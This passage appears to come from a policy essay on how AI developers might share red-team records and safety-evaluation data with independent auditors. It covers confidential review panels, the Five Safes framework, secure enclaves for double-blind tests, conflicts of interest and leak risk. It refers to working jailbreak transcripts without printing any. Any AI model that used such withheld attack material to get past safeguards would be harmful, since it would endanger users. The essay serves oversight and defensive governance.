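Authors might try to get a more secret tier by calling ordinary material too dangerous to publish. Ordinary reviewers would check the requested tier against the type of claim, and the panel could order more openness. Authors who refused would have their claim downgraded, and those who had requested secrecy in bad faith would have their paper rejected. The rules would cover any paper that reports a test for dangerous abilities such as cyberattack or self-replication, whatever the test found, so authors could not avoid them by playing down a result.

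The third objection is that a panel could leak attacks or come under the influence of the companies it reviews. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that members work in a secure environment run by a partner, such as a national AI safety institute or the evaluation non-profit METR. Members could not keep local copies, and the system would log their access. Such partners are better prepared than a conference, but their security is still developing. On 1 October 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, one of the proposed partners, described recent security changes to its own evaluations and "the work that remains".

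To limit influence, panel members would step aside if they had published with an author in the past five years or had received funding from the submitting organisation in the past two. But the panel is supposed to work without knowing who the authors are, so someone outside it would have to compare the names. Members might still recognise a company's model.

### How often anyone checks

Navaie argues for stricter rules partly because independent checks seem to be rare. None of the ten papers in the pilot survey cited one. Navaie concludes that the practice cannot be common, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 0% to 27.8%. That interval accounts only for sampling error. Navaie also coded the papers alone, so a second reader might have found a check that Navaie missed.

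The other results suggest that authors are more willing to admit their work's limits than to let others test them. Nine of the ten papers discussed their remaining risks or uncertainties in some depth, but only one met the pilot's standard for transparency.

Navaie also scored eight influential papers from 0 to 2 on each of the code's eight principles. A second person scored three of the papers and gave the same score in 83% of the 24 cases. Weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily, was 0.79. This is fair evidence that two people can apply the scoring rules similarly, but three papers are very few, and Navaie did not choose the eight at random.

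Navaie's summary of this audit does not match the audit's figures. Navaie writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group of papers, but the averages are 0 for the two papers on red teaming and safety evaluation, 0.75 for the four on training models from human preferences, and 1 for each of the other two papers. A score of 1 can mean that the authors checked their own work thoroughly, so outside checks may still have been rare. The two red-teaming papers also scored 0 for releasing their materials, which would make it hard for others to check their work.

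### Downloads, panels and secure rooms

A gated download is the simplest form of controlled access. Sites such as Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, can require users to log in, share their contact details and accept conditions before they receive a file. The owner can approve each request by hand or have the site approve them all automatically. Gating discourages casual misuse and gives the owner a list of recipients, but the owner has no technical control over downloaded copies. Gating suits prompts that are unpleasant but not very useful to an attacker.

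Auditors can read more dangerous records where the records are stored, instead of receiving copies. In a secure room, visitors read files on computers that cannot send anything out, and staff check any notes that visitors take with them. A remote workspace, like those that medical data-sharing bodies use, applies similar controls through software.

Statistical agencies have long run such services for confidential data about people, and many use a framework called the Five Safes. The UK's statistics office developed it, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Building confidence in the handling and use of data*. Its five questions follow in the wording of the Five Safes website, with possible answers for a red-team dataset.

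| Part | Question | Possible answer for red-team records |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is the use "appropriate, lawful, ethical and sensible"? | The auditor wants to measure how often the judge was wrong |
| Safe people | Can the users be trusted? | Two approved experts, with no ties to the developer, have signed an agreement |
| Safe data | Does the data itself carry a disclosure risk? | Yes, because the jailbreaks still work |
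| Safe settings | Does the facility limit unauthorised use or mistakes? | The experts read the transcripts in a room without internet access |
| Safe outputs | Are the results safe to release? | The experts leave with error counts and no quotations |

A system's managers have to consider all five answers together, because a strict setting can make up for risky data. An auditor of red-team records needs to see the dangerous parts, so the other four controls have to be stricter.

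Output checks also need a narrower purpose than usual. The UK Data Service's *What is the Five Safes framework* describes a lab that screens results so that they reveal nothing confidential. If a developer's own staff screened an auditor's notes, they could remove a damaging conclusion and call it a security risk. Someone independent should do the screening, under a written rule that they may remove instructions and attack details but not findings.

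### Running a test without handing over the data

An enclave lets two parties run a test together while hiding their material from each other. It is a computing environment in which the processor encrypts everything in memory, so that even the owner of the machine cannot read it. The processor also signs a hash of the software it is running, using a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. A test of a private model on private prompts works as follows:

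1. One party rents the enclave, and both compare the signed hash with the software they expect.
2. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the prompts, through encrypted connections.
3. Each party reviews and approves the other's code. Either may hide some lines if a program confirms that the hidden lines use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
4. The enclave runs the test, sends the result to whoever the parties agreed should receive it, and shuts down.

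Outside testing usually exposes one side's secrets. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) objects that many proposals protect the developer's model by keeping it on the developer's servers, so the evaluator has to send its prompts there. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, 2025) proposes using enclaves to make the results of safety benchmarks verifiable.

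In 2024 UK AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for such tests, held a rehearsal with public material. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, report that they ran GPT-2, an old open model, on five rows of a biology dataset. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds. The parties spent the rest agreeing on what to run. Anthropic could see the evaluation code but not the dataset, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025).

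A trial with real confidential material followed in August 2026. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unpublished prompts from MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark. Singapore's AI safety institute ran its own private prompts on the same model. The announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), says that the evaluators could not see the model's parameters and that Google could not see the prompts.

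The technical report *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) gives neither scores nor the number of prompts. The trial is therefore evidence that two organisations can run such a test, but not of how safe the model is. The model was also small enough to run on a single graphics processor, while the largest models would need many linked enclaves.

The evaluators still had to trust Google a good deal. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer do not collude against them. Here Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner, and its services signed and verified the report on the enclave's software. AVERI could not inspect all the code that ran the model, because rewriting it with open components would have taken too much work. Trask and colleagues disclose these limits and plan to address them. A later trial could use a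 different company's cloud and an independent verifier. Since March 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has had an agreement with OpenMined to research private evaluation methods, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026).

The same technology could help audit stored red-team records. A developer could load its transcripts into an enclave, an auditor could load a second judge, and both could receive the recomputed attack success rate. The auditor would first check the transcripts against a hash published at the time of the test, because an enclave does not prevent someone from altering a file before uploading it. This works only for checks that a program can do, and a program cannot judge whether weapon instructions are correct.

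### Who chooses the auditors and who pays them

The industry brief refers to "trusted" networks without saying who decides whom to trust. If the developer decides, it can leave out the researchers most likely to find a fault. Government testers depend on developers' goodwill too. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the institute's work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, which suggests that either company could end it.

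Under the NeurIPS proposal, the conference's senior programme committee assigns each paper to a review body, so that authors cannot pick a lenient one. But authors may ask for a different body because of "prior adversarial engagement". An organisation that had embarrassed a company by breaking its model could fit that description, and would often be the best qualified reviewer. The committee makes the final decision, and it should require evidence of unfairness, not just of past criticism. Navaie would choose by lottery which important claims are independently verified, which makes it harder for a developer to steer auditors away from a weak result.

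Auditors who depend on developers for income have a reason to judge them leniently. Under the NeurIPS proposal, staff of an evaluation organisation may join the panel if no single developer provides most of its funding. An organisation that received 45% of its income from each of two developers would meet this condition, even though losing either one would remove almost half its income. A limit on total funding from all developers would work better. Navaie suggests that funders set aside 5–10% of their safety research budgets for attempts to refute prominent claims, so that auditors don't need money from the companies they review.

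Whoever rents an enclave can switch it off, so a developer who rents one could stop a test before the result comes out. The parties should therefore agree in advance to report every run that either of them stops.

### What auditors may publish, and what they might leak

An audit is of little use to the public if the auditor cannot report a bad result. The NeurIPS panel would write a public statement of 200 to 500 words for each paper, but it would appear inside the published paper. If the panel found serious faults and the authors withdrew the paper, the public might never learn of the faults, and the company could repeat the claim in a model report. The parties to an enclave test choose who receives the result, so they could agree to give it only to the developer. Before seeing any records, auditors should therefore secure the right to publish their conclusions.

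Every additional reader increases the risk of a leak. If each person with access had an independent 1% chance (an invented figure) of leaking an attack in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 7% with seven people and 63% with 100. A small panel may therefore see material that a wide "trusted network" should not. The Forum's networks could also include rival developers and vendors, which would have commercial uses for what they read.

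The proposals disagree about whether to name the people involved. Vishwarupe and colleagues would have panel members sign with their roles instead of their names, while Navaie would name everyone who approves a restriction, so that their reputations are at stake. Naming people makes careless decisions less likely, but it lets attackers know whom to approach. One solution would be to name the people who decide what to withhold and keep secret which experts have read the working attacks.

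Critics can also lose access without being rejected, because audits take time, computing power and legal advice that a university group may not have. Navaie acknowledges that demanding standards could favour well-funded organisations and proposes grants, free computing and shared testing software. Navaie's appeal procedure lets people challenge a restriction, the committee's independence or a delay beyond the review date. It does not mention appeals by researchers who were refused access, although they may need appeals most.

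### Whether controlled access replaces openness

Once there is a respectable way to disclose records confidentially, developers may use it for records they could have published. A "confidentially reviewed" label could satisfy regulators and journalists even though only a handful of people had seen the evidence. Those people might also miss errors that a larger group would catch. Researchers not appointed by any developer corrected the exaggerated claims about universal jailbreaks and translated requests. The NeurIPS proposal is public, so any reader can notice the mistake in its invented example, where training "reduces" a refusal rate from 71% to 94%.

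Defenders of controlled access reply that the usual alternative is secrecy. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which AI developers scored 40 out of 100 on average. Fully publishing working attacks on current models would be dangerous, so letting a panel of seven see them is better than letting nobody see them. Vishwarupe and colleagues make public release the default and require a written reason for anything less.

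The reply is convincing for transcripts that contain working attacks, but not for whole datasets. In the invented test of 500 prompts, the panel needs the 30 harmful answers and a sample of the refusals. If a developer also disclosed harmless fields, such as the rubric and the sampling settings, only to the panel, it would be using controlled access to avoid ordinary scrutiny. Reviewers can prevent this by deciding separately who may see each field of the record. The industry brief already sorts information by type, but it has no outside reviewer who could tell a company that it had withheld too much.
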